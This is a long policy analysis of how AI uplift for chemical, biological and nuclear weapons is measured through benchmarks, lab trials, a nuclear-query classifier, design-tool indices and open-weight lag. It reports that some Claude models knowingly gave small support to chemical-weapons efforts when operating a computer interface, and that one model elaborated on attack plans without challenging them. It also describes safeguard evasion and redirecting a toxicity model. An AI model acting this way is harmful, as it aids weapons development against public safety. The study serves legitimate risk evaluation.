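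The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has a harder and more recent comparison. Its Chemistry QA has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Specialists with PhDs scored 48%, compared with 38% on the equivalent biology test. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, concludes that models now outperform PhD specialists in both subjects. It reports a best biology score about 60% above the expert baseline and describes chemistry as "quickly catching up", but gives no chemistry figure in the text.

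Part of that gap may arise because the institute reports models' scores relative to those of experts, who did better in chemistry (48%) than in biology (38%). A model that scored 61% in both subjects would be about 60% above the experts in biology but only 27% above them in chemistry.

The institute also asks models to troubleshoot experiments that have gone wrong. Experts scored 38% on the chemistry questions and 44% on biology, and every leading model the institute now tests outperforms experts at troubleshooting. Other models grade the answers, and the institute is still working on how to validate that grading. It has run laboratory checks on selected biology protocols written by models, but it reports no such check for chemistry.

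### A shared label for chemistry and biology

Developers usually assess chemical and biological weapons together, so it is hard to tell how they judge the chemical risk alone. In 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first launch it treated as "High" capability in its combined biological and chemical domain, but the warning quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* was about novices causing severe biological harm. GPT-6 Astra's joint rating is also based partly on virology.

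Anthropic's 2026 cards also use a joint category. In May, after testing for risks including chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, it called the model's uplift "limited" for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but acknowledged uncertainty.

Anthropic is more cautious about its strongest models. In an outside review of the risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. The open question for Anthropic is whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The most recent automated test of this that MCNAIR knows of is a biological task, designing RNA sequences. Because the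 category covers chemical "or" biological weapons, a model could qualify on its biological capabilities alone.

SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 has a similar imbalance. WMDP's chemistry section is the only chemistry test among the card's biological and chemical capability results. The card also reports that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous chemical requests in an internal test, up from 96.7% for Grok 4.5, but that test measures the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge of chemistry.

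Safeguards can also fail in ways that a question-and-answer test would miss. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to a passage quoted by SOFX, a defence news site, this included knowingly giving small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. Anthropic observed this in testing, so it is not evidence of real attempts to develop such weapons.

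### Why a chemistry score is weaker evidence

Much of the knowledge behind chemical weapons has been in print for decades, so a model provides uplift only if it is more helpful than libraries and search engines. Virology troubleshooting depends more on tacit knowledge, which is harder to look up.

Governments have also long restricted making or possessing certain compounds and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, according to the paper *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*. Li and colleagues add that an offender could not rely on large chemical suppliers and would usually have to work outside a regulated laboratory, where many reactions are much harder to control.

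Scale is another obstacle. A chemical agent does not multiply as a pathogen does, or spread from a small release as a contagious one can, so harming more people requires more of the agent, more ingredients and more equipment. The agent also endangers anyone who makes, stores or moves it. A model with a higher WMDP score does not reduce these obstacles unless its advice helps someone overcome them.

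Such advice is possible, which is partly why Li and colleagues defend testing knowledge. Writing about biology, they argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken physical obstacles, and that some knowledge helps people get around them. The same could be true of chemistry, though answering a multiple-choice question about procurement is far easier than obtaining a controlled substance. Safeguards may also be weaker in chemistry than in biology. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards were often much easier to defeat for malicious requests outside biology, but it did not give a separate result for chemical weapons.

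### The toxic-molecule demonstration of 2022

The best-known demonstration of AI and chemical weapons used drug-discovery software, not a chatbot. The company that developed the software was invited to speak at an arms-control conference in 2021, and its researchers considered how someone might misuse it. They changed a model that normally penalised predicted toxicity to reward it instead, and published the results in 2022.

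The model proposed tens of thousands of molecules in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design. The molecules included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be more toxic. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* calls the episode a "wake-up call" and notes that the researchers used publicly available data.

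The results included known agents, which suggests that the search had reached a dangerous region of chemistry. But the researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction. The demonstration also did not show that anyone could synthesise them, obtain the ingredients, produce a useful amount or keep the product stable. A new molecule would not remove an offender's main obstacles, since known agents are already toxic enough to kill. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a design tool, but the number of molecules proposed would be a poor indicator of proliferation.

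### Why nuclear tests are secret

A nuclear benchmark needs an answer key, but the answers to the most relevant questions are classified. Publishing them would reveal the information the test was meant to protect. An AI company's staff would also struggle to grade a model's answers, because they could not check them against classified facts.

A public score for nuclear knowledge would have limited value, because a model could learn a lot of weapons physics without making fissile material, the main barrier to a nuclear weapon, any easier to obtain. Radiological weapons do not require fissile material, but there are few public tests for them either. SpaceXAI publishes one result that covers both nuclear and radiological weapons. Grok 4.6 scored 97.9% on a test by the company Scale AI that measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests appropriately.

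Anthropic has partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, NNSA specialists have tried to get dangerous information out of Claude models, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic's August 2025 account of the partnership includes neither a score for Claude's nuclear knowledge nor the specialists' findings.

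### The nuclear-query classifier

The partnership did produce one set of published figures. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into the two groups.

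To test the classifier, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts instead of using real conversations, to protect users' privacy, according to FedScoop's report *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

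These percentages reveal the mix of prompts. If *h* is the share that were concerning, and the only errors were missed concerning prompts, then:

0.962 = 1 − *h*(1 − 0.948)

This gives *h* ≈ 0.73. In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. The absence of false positives in the test is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, false flags would far outnumber true ones if malicious conversations are very rare.

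The test may also have been easier than real use. Anthropic revised the classifier in response to the NNSA's feedback and repeated the cycle. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used the artificial prompts for both training and testing. The classifier might have scored lower on new prompts.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where it did flag some harmless conversations, including some about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic staff who were testing Claude's defences and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the original test because the staff had not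 written their prompts for the classifier, although the prompts were still deliberately worrying. Anthropic has not published error rates for real traffic.

### What outsiders can infer

When a test is secret, outsiders have to infer the results from what the developer does next, and the classifier is ambiguous evidence. A company would have good reason to build one if it learned that its model had dangerous nuclear knowledge, but also if it found nothing alarming and wanted protection against future models. The decision to keep releasing Claude is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not state in its account what result would have prevented a release.

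Some gaps in developers' reports are not due to secrecy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares these reports with STREAM, a set of 23 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The report on OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report's best result for any benchmark was 5 of 19.

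The UK AI Security Institute keeps its chemistry questions private but publishes their number, the experts' average score and the general trend in models' results. The NNSA could in principle do the same, for instance by announcing whether each new model did better than the last on a fixed set of classified questions. But if a high score on a classified test were made public, everyone with access to the model would learn that its answers about nuclear weapons were probably correct. The chemistry tests mostly avoid this problem.

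## Laboratory trials that measure what people can do with AI help

Laboratory trials test directly whether a model's answers help people do lab work. Researchers give the same task to people with and without AI and measure the uplift, which is how much AI improves performance. Trials are still leading indicators, but the best ones test production as well as knowledge.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

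The largest public trial in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological or chemical materials, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. The control group of 76 could not use AI, while the other 77 people could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Most participants were undergraduates, and all had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group.

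The five tasks together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants measured out small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells, and measured a quantity of RNA. They had 39 four-hour sessions and as many attempts as they liked. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no methods, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

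Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the cell, DNA and virus tasks as its primary endpoint, the main result by which they would judge it. Four of the 77 people with AI completed these tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

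The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had designed the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling lie well inside the interval. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. Because the team chose this analysis after the trial, it carries less weight than the primary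 endpoint, although alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The upper end of the interval matters most for weapons risk because it makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold gain, unlikely for novices using the AI models of mid-2025.

Most of the smaller results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people were tracked throughout and had to pass each step of a task to reach the next, so a few able participants could tilt most of the 22 comparisons.

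A modest gain could still matter if it applied throughout a long project. If a project had five independent stages and AI made each one 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 5.8 times as likely to succeed (1.42⁵). Real stages are not independent, since someone who struggles with one is likely to struggle with the next. The trial also shows no sign of such compounding. The pooled model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks.

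Five novices in the control group completed the core tasks without any AI, and more than half of the group grew cells successfully. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some of the tacit skill cited as a barrier in biosecurity arguments may be easier to learn from videos and practice than previously assumed.

The nine people who completed the core tasks did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The researchers also simplified the DNA work and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. However, participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions, whereas a real offender could.

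### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, far smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Researchers asked ten employees with no wet-lab experience to put a gene into bacteria so that the bacteria would make a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

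On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the work, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference and the four successes were distributed at random, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that after second attempts, four people with AI and three without had completed the work, but laboratory analysis confirmed the product for only three and two people respectively. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden a difference between the groups.

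The pilot is more useful for what it shows about designing trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because uplift cannot be detected if most of the control group succeeds anyway. The Cambridge trial had the opposite problem. If a task is so hard that people with AI also fail, comparing success rates is just as uninformative. Both teams therefore favour recording progress at each step, so that a trial yields information even when few people finish.

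### Larger gains on a screen

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems from eight sets of tests, including VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one coding task each, either with or without AI. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were of the same generation as those in the Cambridge trial.

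Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. The table puts the three trials on the same scale by dividing each result with AI by the result without it.

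| Trial | Measure | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues | Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Confirmed product after two attempts | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |
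| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy across all tests | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score on VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score on long virology design tasks | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 |

Novices with AI beat the average expert on VCT, but AI did not improve their results on the long virology design tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the scientific paper behind the task, which removed the AI group's advantage in finding it. If so, AI helps novices partly by leading them quickly to the right source.

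### Why written gains shrink at the bench

The Cambridge trial and the computer-based study used similar models and similar people, so their different tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. Some of the skill involved is hard to put into words. Both groups in Cambridge rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample free of contamination. In Los Alamos, volunteers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have.

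Novices also have trouble noticing when a model is wrong. In the DNA task in Cambridge, models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

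Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, even in on-screen tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group.

A model can also do better without its user. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI scored 25.3% while the best model alone scored 49.2%, so the novices must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is riskier in the lab, where following a wrong recommendation can waste days of work.

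A benchmark score is closer to what a skilled user could get out of a model, while a trial measures what ordinary users did get out of it. That gap could close without a new model if people learned to ask better questions or companies built better interfaces. Practice alone may not be enough, since people in the Cambridge trial who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

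### Trials with trained biologists

Early studies of planning on paper included people with more training. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI ran a similar study that year with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly useful as a baseline.

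Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with much stronger models. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, it gave PhD biologists with no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of the six-person control group, which had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical errors. A protocol with fewer critical errors is closer to working, but it fails until someone has fixed them all. Anthropic adds that even a perfect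 protocol would be difficult to carry out.

Two other results from this trial are reasons for caution. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with about ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. In addition, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors when it worked alone with software tools, so adding a biologist with a PhD did not visibly improve on the model's performance.

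In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed, and they found the results consistent with those from earlier models. They also noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas rather than challenging them.

Anthropic separately asked more than a dozen specialists to question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant specific help that saves an expert meaningful time. Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that they might have this impression because people cannot recognise errors outside their own field, the same problem the Cambridge novices had.

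All of Anthropic's results concern written work. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with trained biologists, who may be the people closest to being able to make a weapon, or any wet-lab trial with models released in 2026. The Cambridge result may understate what AI adds for a trained biologist, who can spot a wrong reagent and ask a precise follow-up question. It could also overstate it, because an expert has less to learn. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

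### How much weight a trial deserves

A wet-lab trial is the most valid of the capability indicators because it directly tests whether AI help improves what people can do in the lab, which researchers can only infer from benchmark scores. It also has a control group and a known number of participants, so researchers can calculate and compare success rates. They can't calculate rates from counts of suspicious accounts or orders when the total is unknown.

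Its weakness is that it can miss a real effect unless many people take part. Suppose AI multiplies the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.42, from 6.6% to 9.4%. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain with a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is roughly 15 times as many people in total as took part in Cambridge, and each would need weeks of laboratory time. A trial of an easier task would need fewer people, but the task would be further from making a weapon.

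Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and by October 2026 their results described models more than a year old. They also caution against treating the results as an estimate of worst-case risk. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody can run such a trial for every new model, since each takes weeks or months to design and carry out. They suggest running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then testing each new model on benchmarks built around those points. Unlike VCT, such benchmarks would have evidence that higher scores go with better results in a laboratory.

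The size of the measured uplift also depends on the comparison. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. If each new model were compared only with its predecessor, every step might look small while the total kept growing. It is also harder to keep AI out of an internet-only control group, because researchers have to block the AI summaries that search engines now show by default.

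Trials use volunteers in place of the people they are meant to represent, and volunteers may give up sooner than a committed offender. Both wet-lab trials also had people work alone, although a real group could divide the tasks. These differences mostly suggest that trials underestimate what a determined group could do. However, both wet-lab trials provided a ready-made laboratory, which tends to make them overestimate it.

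### From test results to capability thresholds

AI developers combine trials with benchmarks and expert opinion to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

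The card for Mythos Preview shows how Anthropic decided on safeguards when its evidence on CB-1 was mixed. The company had said that a median rating of 2 from its specialists would be a meaningful sign of CB-1, and the model received that rating. A top rating of 4 from at least a third of the specialists would have suggested CB-2, but none gave one. The protocol trial was evidence against CB-1, since participants made far more errors than the mark allowed. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether any model passes CB-1, but it applied the corresponding safeguards.

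Companies have taken a precautionary approach to these decisions from the start. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" as a precaution, without claiming definitive proof of the danger. Threshold announcements like these mean that a company is no longer confident its model is safe without extra protection, even if no one has observed a novice succeed with the model's help.

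Such an announcement still adds to the public evidence, because companies can test helpful-only versions of their models and see results that they do not fully publish. Stronger safeguards also cost money and annoy legitimate users, so a company has little reason to declare that a model has reached a threshold unless the evidence is worrying. An announcement that a model has not reached a threshold deserves less trust, because the company benefits from that conclusion.

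A finding that a model has reached a capability threshold is less informative once such findings become routine. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in July 2026, and has since applied the CB-1 protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5 too. Another CB-1 finding for a leading model now adds almost no information. Announcements by different companies are not independent confirmations either, because the companies use some of the same tests.

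CB-2 is still informative because Anthropic has not declared that any model has reached it, but models appear to be getting closer. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, noting that the conclusion depends heavily on tests run by people and calling for larger tests and independent assessment.

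The wording of CB-2 has also changed. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the actors in question, and said it would probably revise the text. The revised threshold requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that crossed the April threshold, read literally, could fall short of the new one, so "not reached" findings from before and after the change do not form a consistent series.

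## Biological design tools and freely downloadable models

Safeguards on a model work only while its developer controls who can use it. Once people can download a model or biological design tool, the developer can no longer refuse their requests, close their accounts or see what they do. Access is therefore a separate indicator from peak capability, which most benchmarks measure.

The most capable systems are not always the most accessible. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) for 14 targets. This is an important step in developing drugs, but Anthropic does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind limits its protein design tool AlphaProteo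 to selected researchers, while other developers let anyone download theirs. The free release of an older tool can change more for outsiders than a new record set by a restricted one.

### Chatbots and design tools

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes chatbots, which may help more people attempt a biological weapon, from design tools, which extend what experts can do. Many AI-generated designs fail, so a novice who downloads a design tool may get a list of sequences with no way to find out which work.

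Sandbrink also warned that combining the two could make more harmful biological agents possible and accessible to more people. In 2024, LaLonde and colleagues listed nine developments that would be reasons to reassess the risk. One was linking chatbots to design tools, which has now happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents can operate specialised biological tools, and developers are adding chat interfaces to design software. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) adds that better coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology. These agents might now do much of the installation work that slowed MITRE's biologists.

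Nobody has measured well how much these links help. The *International AI Safety Report* finds little research on the question and describes a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much. But even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands, because they have specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

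### The Global Risk Index

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which rates tools on both capability and access. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the team built it. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches, or 1,131 in total. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.)

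The team judged that 367 of these tools might have leading capabilities. They chose 57 for detailed assessment, aiming to cover a range of tasks, technical designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. They scored each tool on those capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores into a single rating.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) "Red", its highest rating. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 required no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, 61.5% of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

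The 23% applies only to the 57 tools, which the team selected partly because they were advanced, so it does not mean that about 260 of the 1,131 are dangerous. The 61.5% is based on so few tools that reclassifying one would change it by about eight points. It also partly reflects the scoring, which counts availability towards the rating and so makes an open tool more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one.

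Another finding avoids that circularity. Chan and colleagues report no correlation in the index between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers were holding back their most dangerous tools, the more capable ones should have been less accessible. The evidence is limited because, in a sample of 57, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 would not be statistically significant by the usual test. Still, it gives no sign that developers restrict access in proportion to risk.

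The index also shows that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and that most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. The number of freely available tools with a high capability score would be a more valid indicator of danger than the total number of tools, since many new tools may be minor variants of old ones or have no plausible use in a weapon.

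Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders cannot compile that number from the index because it does not name the 57 tools. Naming them could direct malicious users to the most dangerous ones, but withholding the names prevents independent researchers from checking the ratings. Manlangit and colleagues, whose paper came out of a hackathon, tried to build a substitute from public databases and found that general registries of AI models missed specialised tools. One registry listed the original version of a well-known protein design tool but none of its three successors.

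Governments have no simple way to fill the gap. A handful of companies make the leading chatbots. Biological tools, by contrast, come from a fairly large number of research groups in several jurisdictions, according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The index found tools from 76 countries. Computing power is also an uncertain guide, because many design tools need little of it. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. This threshold would have missed smaller tools, and the government revoked the order in January 2025.

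The ratings also become outdated quickly. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory. RAND plans to search the web automatically for new tools, screen them first with a language model and pass priority cases to experts. It will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted government users.

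### Capabilities of concern

A tool's risk rating depends on which capabilities count as dangerous. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) recommend testing a model's capabilities rather than checking whether it deals with pathogens on an official list. Modern biotechnology can use parts of one organism to give another a new trait, so a list of whole organisms can miss a threat and create false confidence.

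Pannu and colleagues matched each kind of biological research that US policy already treats as needing risk assessment with an AI capability. Their examples include designing pathogens that spread more easily within or between host species, viral variants that evade immunity, and more toxic molecules. In May 2025 they judged that researchers had fully realised and validated only one of their examples, the viral variants that evade immunity. Researchers had explored designing more toxic molecules only on computers.

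Pannu and colleagues prioritize capabilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals or plants. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread between people can still harm large groups, but the damage is self-limiting. With this priority, evaluators may overlook smaller attacks, which could be more likely. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional biosafety practice gives more attention to common, less severe risks.

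The list would be most useful as an indicator if analysts recorded when a model first showed each capability on a computer, when a laboratory confirmed it, and when anyone could download a tool that had it. The gaps between these dates can be large. Researchers have used the Evo family of AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. But Chan and colleagues found no published study in which a laboratory had validated a new human pathogen designed by AI. They also stress that designing a viable organism is a separate achievement from designing one with dangerous properties.

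Assessing tools one at a time may miss what they can do together. Peppin and colleagues recommended analysing how chatbots and biological tools interact with every stage of making and using a harmful biological agent, including access to materials and skills. The Global Risk Index rates tools individually, so two tools could both remain rated Amber rather than Red even if they became dangerous when an AI agent combined them.

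### How far open-weight models lag

For chatbots, the equivalent question is when an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, matches a closed one. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its *Open-weight models* shows that the lag is longer in some fields.

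| What Epoch AI measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page, provides a dated example. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another general score. By 17 June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had scored 51, matching OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4, which had reached that level 3.4 months earlier and so no later than early March. By then the closed model Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. GLM-5.2 was thus nine points behind the best closed model but only 3.4 months behind the first closed model at its own level.

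For weapons risk, how long downloadable models take to match closed ones matters more than how many points they trail by. If a certain level of ability is enough to help someone make a weapon, the risk depends on when a downloadable model reaches that level, even if closed models are far ahead by then.

Neither general index measures biology, and the cyber result shows that a general lag may not apply in a specific field. Open-weight models could be further behind in biology if their developers exclude pathogen data from training or have fewer specialised datasets. The gap could be smaller if most of the relevant knowledge comes from published papers that every developer uses.

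Measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology would require scores for successive open-weight models on a test such as VCT. OpenAI's closed o3 model scored 43.8% on VCT in April 2025. If the general lag of four months applied, an open-weight model would have matched that score in about August 2025, or in about November if the lag were seven months. Under the same assumptions, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra's score of 55.8% between January and April 2027. These dates are only illustrative.

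Evaluators would also need to treat refusals consistently. People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the fairest comparison is with a helpful-only version of the closed model. Otherwise the closed model's refusals would make the lag look too short. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that the lag on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model, but notes that different benchmarks can change the apparent gap considerably. Both approaches also use simple, standardised software, which may not show what a model can do with the tools it was built for.

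### Releases, downloads and use

Release dates have an advantage as an indicator because anyone can check when a developer posted a model and what the licence allows, and users have little opportunity to manipulate that record. However, the record does not show who uses the model or for what.

Download counts are a weak indicator of malicious use. They do not reliably measure the number of users, because one laboratory may download a tool repeatedly, an automated system may fetch it every night, and one person may pass copies to many others. A surge could follow a successful paper on drug design. Even an accurate count of users would not show their intentions, and changes in legitimate use would probably hide any change in malicious use.

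"Open source" is also a loose measure of access. Of the 57 tools in the index, 47 had at least one open-source component, but the developer could have published the code without the trained model. Even a fully open tool may take skill to install and need laboratory data to be useful.

Removing a tool from its website stops new downloads there, but people who already have copies can still use and share them. An index that counted only the tools currently on offer would fall after a removal despite these remaining copies. A better measure would count every capable tool ever released freely, and remove a tool only if it stopped working or became irrelevant.

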